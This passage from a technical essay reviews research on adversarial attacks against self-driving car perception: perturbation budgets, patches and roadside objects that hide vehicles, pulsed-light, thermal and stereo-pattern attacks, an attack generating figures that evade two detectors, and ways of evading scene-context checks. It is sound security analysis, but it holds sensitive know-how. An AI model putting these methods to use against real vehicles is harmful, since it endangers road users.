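The budget example adds up the changes needed to break the three objects, which is correct if the budget limits the sum of all changes (the L1 norm). With an L2 budget the squares add up, so breaking two objects takes √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so breaking three objects takes no more of the budget than breaking one.

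| What the budget limits | One object | Two objects | Three objects | Objects lost with a budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Root of the summed squares (L2) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker doesn't have to divide a budget among objects. Changing the pixels around one pedestrian leaves the full allowance for the pixels around the next, so three separate attacks fit into one image without interfering with each other. Since this is the most common budget, many published results come from a setting in which the number of objects offers little protection.

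Objects that depend on the same pixels can still be harder to attack together, because the change that breaks detection of one may not work for the other. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes an attack on a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5. In an image whose objects did not overlap, the attack made the detector fail on all of them within 90 iterations. In another image, where the box of an orange lay inside the box of a person, it took about 580. Two images are too few to establish the effect, but the difference is in the expected direction.

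An attacker's patch covers only one small region, and most of the objects lie outside it. The patch could still affect those objects, because a detection can depend on pixels outside the object's own box. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, searched for the smallest set of pixels that is enough by itself to make a detector report a given object. At least part of the set lay outside the object's box in 62% of cases for a recent YOLO model and 63% for RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The pixels outside the box matter less than those inside. Simple changes to the outside pixels removed 3.3% of YOLO's detections, compared with 7.8% for the inside pixels. In the most confident detections, an average of 94% of the set lay inside the box.

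Even when detections depend only weakly on a shared region of the image, an attacker who can print any pattern there benefits, because the same pattern affects every object that depends on the region. If a patch that takes 0.6 units of effort lies where all three objects in the example are sensitive enough, that one patch makes all three fail. Lee and Kolter demonstrated this in 2019 with a patch that did not touch the objects it hid. It suppressed virtually everything that YOLOv3 had detected, including objects far from the patch, wherever it was placed in the image.

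Later evidence on distance is less favourable to the attacker. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* reports that such patches were less effective against objects farther from the patch. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, the patch that failed on the Jeep's roof was also supposed to suppress detections of neighbouring objects.

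### A cylinder beside the road

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied whether an object standing in the scene can disturb the detection of other vehicles. They optimised the shape and surface pattern of a cylinder 2 metres high and 60 centimetres across. The targets were three detectors that combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. Li and colleagues digitally inserted the cylinder into thousands of recorded street scenes, with the correct perspective in every camera. As a control, they inserted a plain grey cylinder in the same place to separate the effect of the pattern from that of blocking the view.

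A vehicle counts as lost if the detector found it with the grey cylinder but, with the adversarial one, places no box on it with a high enough IoU. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, and with realistic occlusion, the three detectors lost 45%, 44% and 25% of the vehicles. These losses include some vehicles that still had a box, but a badly misplaced one.

In that experiment the cylinder stood 10 centimetres from a rear corner of the target vehicle, and each targeted vehicle appears to have had its own cylinder. A different test better shows how one object can affect a whole scene. Li and colleagues put cylinders at random places between 7 and 27 metres from the ego vehicle, always in full view. One of the detectors lost 17.5% of the vehicles with one cylinder, 30.0% with three, and 79.3% with ten. Ten grey cylinders lowered its mAP from 30.9% to 21.5%, and ten adversarial ones lowered it to 3.4%.

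A single cylinder can hide vehicles it isn't touching, but the detector still finds most vehicles, and hiding all of them takes a conspicuous number of cylinders. The 17.5% is an average over all scenes, so it could come from losing one vehicle in most scenes or every vehicle in a few. The physical test was only a proof of concept. With a printed cylinder beside a real car, the detector shifted the car's bounding box in one example and reported a second, nonexistent car in another.

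### Are many objects harder to attack than one?

Any change that causes errors on four objects also causes errors on three of them, so making everything fail can't be easier than making part of it fail. *SwitchPatch* (2025) contains a similar proof for a patch that must achieve a different goal under each of several preset conditions. As goals are added, fewer patterns satisfy them all. The same logic applies here, although the goals in that paper are not objects in one scene.

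A crowded scene is not necessarily safe, because an attacker may need only one object to fail. If an attack has a 30% chance of breaking each of the four objects in a scene and the results are independent, it breaks all four in 0.8% of scenes and at least one in 76%. If the results are perfectly correlated, both figures are 30%. In practice, how quickly the chance of total failure falls as objects are added depends on how much of the attack the objects can share.

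Early papers expected an attack's chance of success to fall quickly as the number of errors it had to cause grew. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) says detectors are hard to attack largely because an attacker must fool all their boxes at once, often thousands of them. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studies networks that perform several tasks on one image. It reports that an attacker could not defeat all the tasks at once, and that some tasks became more robust when the attack also had to cover others.

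Geometry partly explains how joint failure differs from many single failures. Each object has a direction in which a small change to the image raises its loss fastest. If the directions for n objects are equally strong and at right angles to one another, an attacker who divides a change of fixed L2 length evenly among them moves the image only 1/√n as far in each direction as when attacking one object alone, which is half as far for four objects. If the directions coincide, the attacker can move the image the full distance for every object at once.

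Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the cost of additional targets on a classifier that decides which of 20 classes appear in a photograph. Their attack looks for the smallest change that flips a chosen set of labels and leaves the rest alone. On one dataset, VOC 2007, the most successful version gave these results:

| Labels the attack had to flip | Typical change per pixel value (of 255 steps) | Targeted labels it failed to flip |
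|---|---|---|
| 1 ("person") | 1.6 | 7% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 20 | 9.2 | 55% |

Attacking 20 labels instead of two took nearly four times the distortion, slightly more than the factor of √10 (about 3.2) that the geometric argument suggests. On a second dataset, VOC 2012, the distortion grew by a similar factor, but the attack failed on only 5% of the 20 labels, so the high failure rate on the first dataset does not always occur. The experiment also differs from an attack on a street scene, because most photographs contain only a few of the 20 classes and flipping all the labels mainly means making the model report classes that are absent.

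Two attacks from 2022 exploit the presence of several objects in a scene. Both train a generator network that can alter any new image in a single pass. Earlier generators had learned mostly from photographs with one dominant object. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents LPD-Attack, which tries to flip every label of an image within an L∞ budget without attacking the objects one by one. It uses the many local differences in a multi-object scene, making the internal features at each place unlike the originals there and more like those from elsewhere in the image. The features of a person's head, for example, may come to resemble those of a bicycle tyre.

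*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, adds CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It generates captions that name pairs of classes, picks one that fits the image badly, such as "car and bicycle" for a picture of a sofa and a bottle, and trains the generator to push the image's features towards that caption. Against unfamiliar models trained on unfamiliar data, GAMA caused about 16% more misclassifications than earlier generators. These results show that attacks can still succeed when a scene contains several objects, but not how success changes with the number of objects.

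The evidence from detectors is mixed. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) reports that attacks succeeded less often at small budgets, even when the attacker knew the models. It attributes this to having to change several objects and fool several models at once. In *ADC* (2021), whose attack had to keep the scene plausible, success also tended to fall as the number of objects grew. Some attacks on trackers, however, do better in crowds.

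The supplement to *Out-of-the-box* has the clearest recent comparison. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran the same attacks on YOLO for images with one detection and for images with several, using a smaller set of 200 images for the latter. Square Attack had a limit on the L2 norm, and Sparse-RS could change at most 0.5% of the pixel values. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Aim | One detection | Several detections |
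|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Remove a detection | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Sparse-RS | Remove a detection | 76.9 | 13.0 |
| Square Attack | Add a ghost | 79.2 | 17.3 |
| Sparse-RS | Add a ghost | 88.2 | 17.6 |

The main text describes the two sets of results as similar, but removal succeeded about a sixth as often when there were several detections. The number of objects may explain only a small part of this drop, because success at adding a ghost fell almost as steeply, and adding a ghost doesn't require the attacker to break any existing detection. Something else probably differed between the two experiments, such as the difficulty of the images.

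By contrast, *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that sometimes succeeded more often against two objects at once than against one. The trigger is the spatial relation between objects, here a person and an umbrella. When the attack targeted both on YOLOv3, average success ranged from 95.41% to 99.99%, and making both vanish was the hardest combination. But this attacker has already changed the model's parameters during training, so the two objects don't have to share a small perturbation budget when the camera takes the picture.

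These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments limit the attacker in different ways. Most of the evidence that extra objects make an attack harder comes from experiments that limit or minimise the total change to the image, so changing the image more for one object leaves less of this budget for the others. The attacks that work well against many objects mostly use a per-pixel limit, a patch that affects distant objects, or a backdoor, none of which forces the attacker to choose between objects. The size of the effect can't be determined from these detector experiments, since none adds targets one by one in the same scenes under a fixed budget. On a real street, an attacker is limited by the size and placement of a poster, and hardly at all by the total change to the camera's pixels, so the protection that Song and colleagues measured probably matters least there.

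## Why redundant sensors may fail together

A poster that hides every pedestrian from a camera has no effect on a radar, so a car with several kinds of sensor may still stop in time. Engineers go further and argue that if the sensors rarely fail at the same moment, a car can be extremely safe even though each sensor is only fairly reliable, and a manageable amount of testing can prove it.

### Three subsystems and a vote

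Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, put the argument in mathematical form in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted at most one dangerous perception error per billion hours of driving. By their figures, human driving in the United States causes about one death per million hours. Testing for that error rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, roughly what 3.3 million American drivers do in a year.

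One proposed design uses three subsystems, each engineered independently and based on a different technology. Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority.

The proof needs two quantities. One is p, an upper limit on each subsystem's rate of safety-critical misses and also on its rate of safety-critical ghosts. The other is c, which measures how strongly the errors depend on each other. For any two subsystems A and B,

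P(A and B both miss) ≤ c × P(A misses) × P(B misses)

If the misses are independent, c = 1. The vote can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, and each pair misses together with a probability of at most cp², so the vote misses with a probability of at most 3cp². The same reasoning gives 3cp² for ghosts, and therefore

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 6cp²

With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testers then only have to show that each subsystem reaches 10⁻⁵, which takes on the order of 10⁵ hours instead of 10⁹.

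Whether the vote meets its target depends on c. If a single cause makes all three subsystems miss whenever one of them does, the vote misses at a rate of 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times the target, and c is 100,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if such a cause accounts for just 1% of each subsystem's misses, the vote misses at a rate of about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the target.

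*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) makes a similar argument for Intel about a design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel has to be able to drive the car alone. If each fails once in 10⁴ hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours. Weast contrasts this with the more traditional design, which merges data from all the sensors into one model of the surroundings. The sensors' overlapping fields of view make the merged design redundant, but its parts are not independent. If mud covers the front camera, software that was designed to use all three sensors may not cope with two.

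Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect c to be close to 1. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras can fail in bad weather but are not affected by metal objects. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss objects, while the lidar may report ghosts where its laser reflects off particles in the air. Since the proof counts misses and ghosts separately, the misses may still be nearly independent. If fog did produce ghosts in two subsystems at once, the car would already be driving slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

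### Objects, frames and fleets

Each subsystem gives one answer for the whole situation, so p is higher when a subsystem tends to miss several objects together. For example, a detector that always misses both or neither of the two pedestrians who cross side by side overlooks the danger far more often than a detector with the same recall whose misses are independent.

Successive frames are not independent either. A camera that takes 30 images a second does not give the detector 30 independent chances to find a pedestrian, because the images are nearly identical. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that a car has to travel between 1 and 10 metres before a new frame counts as independent evidence. At 20 metres per second, the longer distance gives two independent frames per second, and a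 car waiting at a junction gets hardly any.

Cars that run the same model also share its errors. Suppose a million cars are always on the road and each has one dangerous perception error per billion hours. The fleet then averages one error about every six weeks. Correlation doesn't change this average, but it makes the errors cluster. If a pattern at one junction causes an error in one car, it may do the same in every car that passes, and an attacker has to find the pattern only once.

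An attacker also chooses when the errors happen. The rate p describes ordinary driving, not how often a subsystem fails under attack. If an attack is under way in one of every million hours of driving, and half of these attacks defeat the vote, they alone cause 5 × 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, 500 times the target. Yet a test of 10⁵ hours has a 90% chance of including no attack, so the measured p would probably not reflect these failures.

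### Networks that fail on the same images

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how correlated the errors of separate neural networks are. The earlier formula for joint misses also applies to two networks, with ρ as the correlation between their errors. When p is very small, the formula is approximately ρp + p², and the first term is much larger than the second unless ρ is about as small as p. If the errors of Weast's two channels had a correlation of just 0.01, the channels would fail together about once in a million hours instead of once in a hundred million.

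Gottschalk and colleagues experimented with small networks that classify images. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs, and varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial parameters. To imitate different sensors, they also trained five networks on three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle.

| Networks compared | Correlation between errors |
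|---|---|
| Letters, same training data | 0.71 |
| Letters, separate training data | 0.57–0.58 |
| Photographs, same training data | 0.73–0.74 |
| Photographs, separate training data | 0.65–0.66 |
| Digits, each network with its own viewing angle | about 0.25 (average over pairs) |

Changing the architecture or the initial parameters made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Separate training data reduced it somewhat, and different views reduced it most. For the letters, networks with separate training data were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of the images. With a correlation of 0.58, the figure is about 6.5%.

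Confidence scores were little help in finding the shared errors. On the images where the networks were most certain, the correlation between their errors was 0.99 or higher, and on those where they were least certain, it fell to about 0.25 for networks with separate training data. Wrong labels in the test set might explain part of the high correlation, since all good networks would appear to fail on mislabeled images. Training two networks to make different mistakes pushed the correlation below 0.3 but also reduced their average accuracy from more than 91% to roughly 72%.

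These networks are far simpler than a car's detectors, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit do. The results therefore can't be used to estimate c for a real car, but they show that training two networks separately doesn't make their errors independent.

More generally, a short test can't confirm that subsystems fail independently. In 10⁵ hours, a subsystem with p = 10⁻⁵ misses about once, which provides almost no data for estimating how often two subsystems miss together. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would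 raise it to 37 billion. The saving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise therefore depends on their reasoning about physics, which their 10⁵ hours of testing can't confirm.

### Faults that reach several sensors

Sensors can fail from a common cause without an attacker. In their review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2026), Possenti, Cianca and colleagues sorted the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact. Their taxonomy weakens one step in the physical argument that sensors fail independently. Fog, rain and snow cause ghosts, and they also shorten a lidar's range and thin out its points. A lidar can therefore miss a distant pedestrian in the same fog that hides her from the camera.

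Several entries apply to all three sensors. Vibration can shift a sensor's position relative to the others, a crash in its driver software can stop its data, and faulty timestamps can make its data seem more recent than they are. When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.8 seconds puts a stationary object 16 metres from its true position. These faults can affect one sensor alone, but a fault in a shared mounting frame, clock or computer could affect all the sensors, even if they work on different physical principles.

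The synergistic faults can violate the assumptions that sensor fusion depends on. For example, fusion has to match each camera box with the right lidar points. A slight shift in a sensor makes the match less accurate, and fog removes some of the points that might have shown the error. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from the single faults instead of observing them on the road, so the taxonomy can't be used to estimate how common they are.

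Redundancy can also hide the first failure. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods may compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. If one of the three subsystems silently stops reporting dangers, the car may seem to drive normally, but the vote will miss a danger whenever either of the other two subsystems misses it, at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit that adds such faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It processes each sensor's data separately and adds at most one fault to each frame, though some faults combine two causes. Testers who want to simulate one cause affecting several sensors must therefore schedule matching faults in each sensor's recording.

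### Light, heat and false distances

Some attacks disturb the image as it forms, before any detector receives it, and so affect many objects at once. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image, which shows detail in both bright and dark areas. Merging works only if the lighting stays the same across exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this condition with pulsed light, which reaches some exposures more than others. The merged image can then be darker than it would be without the extra light.

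The researchers tested eight camera platforms. The attack severely darkened 50.0% of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. It triggered the Wyze camera's built-in response to poor visibility in all ten trials. Steady light and randomly timed flashes did not trigger that response. The researchers then tested a parked comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of its frames. The display stopped showing the state of the planned path, but the researchers don't attribute this to a specific component.

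The attack needs a direct line of sight and works best in low light, at short range and when the light points almost straight at the camera. It isn't designed for cameras that record the whole range of brightness in a single shot. Discarding the inconsistent exposure before merging may be a defence, and in a controlled test it reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. Domeke and colleagues did not test lidar or radar, and nothing about the method suggests it would disturb a radar.

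Thermal cameras can serve as a backup in darkness and fog because they detect heat, but a strong heat source can make pedestrians elsewhere in the image fainter, since the cameras adjust each image's contrast to the spread of temperatures in it. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) studied this effect in three thermal cameras, testing three detectors that used thermal images alone and two models that fused thermal with visible images. Mean average precision fell by 50% for pedestrian detection and by 45% for the fusion models, so the visible images seem to have made up for little of the loss. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the heat source caused the system to miss up to 100% of pedestrians. The researchers also exploited the cameras' periodic recalibration to produce false obstacles that appeared minutes after the attack had ended.

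The way the software combines the sensors can make this worse. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, warns about fusion that relies on the thermal camera whenever the visible image is dark. A false thermal signal can then determine the result by itself, even though the car has two sensors.

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from its two lenses and measuring how far it shifts between them. A repeating pattern can mislead the camera because many of its points look alike. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to change the measured distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also targeted five depth-estimation methods that use only stereo images and one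 that adds lidar.

A 20-metre error in distance can make a car brake too weakly to stop in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to brake at 6.7 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If the obstacle appears to be 50 metres ahead, the planner may set braking at only 4 m/s². The second lens offers no protection, because the system needs both images to calculate a single distance.

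### One object, two detectors

In November 2026, *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy more directly by attacking two perception systems with the same object. One was YOLOv10x, a camera detector, and the other was MambaFusion, which fuses camera and lidar data. The aim was to create an object that looks like a pedestrian but that both detectors miss.

A language model repeatedly changed a text description of the object's shape and appearance, and a generator built a three-dimensional figure from the description. The search used only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores, and kept a change if it made the attack more effective and the figure still resembled a pedestrian. Li and colleagues inserted the figures into 50 recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, 5 to 15 metres in front of the car, and turned each one to face four directions. They simulated both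 the camera image and the lidar points.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the detectors missed the figure. The last column is the product of the two detectors' individual miss rates, which is how often both would miss the figure if their errors were independent.

| Inserted figure | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated pedestrian | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
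| Random changes | 14.1 | 35.0 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Optimised against the camera detector | 78.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 17.9 |
| Optimised against the fusion detector | 15.0 | 87.0 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Optimised against both | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 |

Redundancy works as intended for ordinary figures. One detector misses 5% of them and the other misses 20%, but both miss only 1%, which is consistent with independent errors. With the random changes, both detectors missed the same figure nearly three times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

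The last row shows a different problem. The joint miss rate is about what independence predicts, so c is close to 1, but the vote is still useless because the attack has raised p so much. If one detector misses 68% of the figures and the other misses 96%, at least 64% are missed by both, however their errors are related. A small c in ordinary driving therefore gives no assurance that the vote will work under an attack that makes every subsystem unreliable.

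The figures also worked on detectors that Li and colleagues had not used in the search. When they replaced the camera detector with DINO, both detectors missed 53.7% of the figures. When they used a different fusion detector, BEVFusion, both missed 66.2%.

These numbers may not hold for cars on the road. The whole test was simulated, with no physical figures or real lidar. The attack hides an object that the attacker has designed, which is much easier than hiding a pedestrian who happens to be crossing. The figure still reflects laser light, so a simpler check for anything solid in the lane might stop the car even if neither detector recognises a pedestrian. Most importantly, both detectors use the camera image, so they are less independent than the channels in Weast's design.

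### What different sensors still achieve

Physically different sensors do make an attack harder, and *Agent-OBJ* contains some of the best evidence for this. Figures optimised against the camera detector alone fooled both detectors only 20.3% of the time. Those optimised against the fusion detector alone did so 13.7% of the time, about as often as random changes. An attacker who doesn't know about the other detector, or can't test against it, therefore loses most of the ability to fool both.

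The attacks on image formation support the same conclusion, because each depends on a weakness of one type of sensor. Pulsed light exploits how cameras merge exposures, heat exploits how thermal cameras adjust contrast, and repeating patterns exploit stereo matching. The experiments with digits also support it, since errors were much less correlated between networks given different views than between networks given the same images. Gupta and Passerone also rank imitating radar echoes as requiring considerably more skill than printing a patch for a camera.

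But requiring more effort from the attacker gives much weaker protection than the p² in the independence argument implies. If two subsystems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. An attacker who can defeat either subsystem doesn't have to wait for both to fail by chance. Defeating both may take about as much effort as defeating each one separately, or less if one object can defeat both. In *Agent-OBJ*, the attack reached a joint success rate of 37.0% with 200 queries to the detectors and 64.0% with 800.

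None of these attack experiments included radar, so it is still unclear how much radar would add. The most informative test would present one physical object to two channels that share no sensor, such as Weast's camera channel and radar-lidar channel, and count how often both miss it.

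## Relations between objects as a check and as a target

A perception system can check objects in a single image against each other, just as it can check one sensor against another. A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a crossing or a street-name sign. If a detector reports a speed-limit sign at an intersection instead, the label may be wrong even if its confidence is high. Such regularities, which researchers call scene context, include which objects occur together, how far apart they usually are, and their relative sizes.

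To measure how well an object fits a scene, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(o, s) = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / −log P(o, s)

Here P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(s) is the share that show scene s, and P(o, s) is the share with both. The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 street photographs show an intersection. If 50 photographs contain a stop sign, 40 of them at an intersection, the pair scores 0.65. If 100 contain a speed-limit sign but only one of these shows an intersection, that pair scores −0.33.

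### How a check catches one wrong label

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, an early context check for detectors, built on Faster R-CNN. SCEME links every proposed region to every other region and to the whole scene. Each region gets a context profile, which combines its own visual features with a record of how the other regions influenced them. For each class, a separate network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the profiles of correctly labelled objects. If the detector calls a stop sign a speed-limit sign, the autoencoder for speed-limit signs gets a profile unlike those it learned from and rebuilds it badly, so the check flags the region.

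SCEME's scores (AUC) ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 across six kinds of attack and two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO. The AUC is the chance that a check rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a test on 1,000 attacked stop signs, SCEME caught 54% when it was allowed to flag 0.1% of clean regions, and 93% when it could flag 10%. Without the explicit record of the other regions, it caught 33% and 91%. Context therefore helped most when false alarms had to be rare. (COCO has no class for speed-limit signs, so this test didn't include the intersection example itself.)

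An alarm doesn't always show which label is wrong. In one image, an attack on a horse also made SCEME flag the person beside it, though Li and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

A second check needs only the detector's output, so it works with any detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns the list of detected objects into a sentence in which each word gives an object's class and its position on a three-by-three grid. The method hides one word at a time, and a language model trained on such sentences estimates how well the reported object fits the rest. The image's score is the lowest of these estimates.

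The table shows the AUC of both checks when they guarded Faster R-CNN, as Yin and colleagues measured it for whole images.

| Error caused by the attack | SCEME, VOC | Language-model check, VOC | Language-model check, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Vanishing | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Fabrication | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The language-model check was much worse at detecting vanished objects, and on COCO it was barely better than guessing. A missing object, unlike a wrong label, leaves nothing that could contradict the neighbouring objects. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 for VOC, so losing one changes the sentence less. If every object vanishes, the published algorithm returns the best possible score, because the score starts at 1 and there are no objects to lower it. SCEME can do better because it still examines the regions that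 the detector has classified as background.

The language-model check also missed wrong labels that fit the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors are likely to be less disruptive. This is true of buses and cars, but not of a pedestrian at the kerb labelled as a pole. A check of this kind could easily miss that error too, because poles are common there.

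### Several wrong labels that fit together

If a wrong label stands out because it doesn't fit the objects detected around it, an attacker can alter those detections too. For example, if the detector reports a speed-limit sign at the junction and also misses the stop line and the crossing, the remaining detections fit an ordinary stretch of road. A context check is then less likely to raise an alarm, even though the detector has made more errors.

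In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) tested attacks against a simple check that accepts a list of labels only if every pair has appeared together in the training images. In their example, the scene contains a crosswalk and a stop sign. Changing only the crosswalk's label to "boat" fails because boats and stop signs never appear together in the training images. If the stop sign's label is also changed to "water", the check accepts the list.

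The attack had to give one object a chosen wrong label and pass the check, without any feedback from the target system. The table gives success rates in per cent on 500 VOC images, each containing two to six objects. The attack was built on Faster R-CNN, which the attacker knew, and also tested on three other detectors. Each pixel value could change by up to 50 steps, enough to be clearly visible.

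| Labels the attack tried to change | Known detector | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 60.0 | 29.8–34.8 |
| All objects, with random labels | 34.0 | 25.4–30.0 |
| All objects, with labels that fit together | 92.6 | 51.2–61.6 |

Changing all the labels at random did worse than changing just one, presumably because random labels tend to contradict each other. Errors on several objects are therefore harder to notice only if they agree with each other. An attacker can make the errors agree, and an accident that hides every object at once also leaves no contradictions. With a limit of 10 steps, the coordinated attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on the detector known to the attacker and 23.2% to 28.2% of the time on the others.

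The same thing happens when the relations are logical instead of statistical. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, studied classifiers that list everything in an image, including broader categories. If such a classifier reports a wheeled vehicle, it should also report some particular kind, such as a bicycle. Attacks that removed one label and held all the others fixed broke this rule, and a check caught 84% to 95% of the successful ones. Attacks that also changed the related labels succeeded on 93% to 100% of images. The check caught none of these, as might be expected, since they were designed to satisfy the rule it applied. Changing each pixel value by about one step was enough. The study tested labels for whole images, so it doesn't show how hard the same attack would be on a detector's boxes.

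Detectors also rely on context when no separate check is present, so attackers can target context itself. For example, Li and colleagues attribute the effect of *SABER*'s roadside cylinder to detectors that depend too heavily on learned associations with the surroundings. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* describes an attack that tries to relabel one object and adds or relabels "helper" objects that usually accompany the new label. To make a detector label a bird as a table, it may also make the detector label another bird as a chair. The helpers raised success on unfamiliar detectors by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

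Plausible context explains only part of that gain. With a limit of 20 steps, attacks on Deformable DETR, one of these detectors, succeeded 37.6% of the time without helpers, 52.6% with random helpers and 58.4% with helpers that fit the context. Most of the improvement came from changing more objects, whether or not they fit, or from the extra attempts, since the attacker could add helpers one at a time and stop as soon as the detector was fooled.

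### Attacking the check itself

The attack in *ADC* (2021) targeted SCEME, whose check uses internal features as well as labels. It searched for a way to change each pixel value by at most 10 steps that would both fool the detector and give every region a normal-looking context profile. The experimenters set the check to flag 10% of clean images. The last two columns show the share of attacks that fooled the detector multiplied by the share of those that also passed the check. All figures are percentages.

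| Aim and dataset | Fooled the detector | Of these, passed the check | Both | Both, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling, VOC | 88.6 | 90.5 | 80 | 19 |
| Vanishing, VOC | 98.6 | 87.2 | 86 | 30 |
| Fabrication, VOC | 68.2 | 96.4 | 66 | 39 |
| Mislabelling, COCO | 86.9 | 83.7 | 73 | 11 |
| Vanishing, COCO | 90.8 | 75.5 | 69 | 11 |
| Fabrication, COCO | 66.4 | 86.1 | 57 | 15 |

The attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and passed the check more than 80% of the time in most cases. Keeping the check's parameters secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a substitute on different images did about as well on VOC, except that vanishing attacks fooled the detector 85.3% of the time instead of 98.6%.

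Evading the check sometimes created further errors. When the attack made the detector label a car as a television, the detector also labelled part of the car park as a table. When another car was relabelled as a bicycle, the detector also found a nonexistent person on top of it. The attack had only one target in each image, but causing other errors as well could help it evade the context check. When the attack could change only the target object, the share of attacks that fooled the detector fell from 88.6% to 66.7%.

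On COCO, the share of attacks that achieved both goals tended to fall as the number of objects grew. *ADC* suggests that changing the target and all the other objects consistently is harder when there are more objects.

False alarms may also explain some of the apparent protection in crowded images. The check flags an image if any one region looks abnormal, so a crowded image has more chances to trigger it even without an attack. But SCEME's original tests avoided this problem by scoring each region separately, and its detection of attacks still generally improved in images with many objects. The protection is therefore probably real, at least against attacks that cause wrong labels. When attacks made objects vanish, the language-model check did worse on the more crowded dataset.

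### Strange scenes that are real

A check that rejects every pair of labels missing from its training images would treat some real scenes as attacks, such as a boat on a trailer at a stop sign, a horse on a motorway or a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. The horse and the sofa are cases where a driver most needs the detection to be right.

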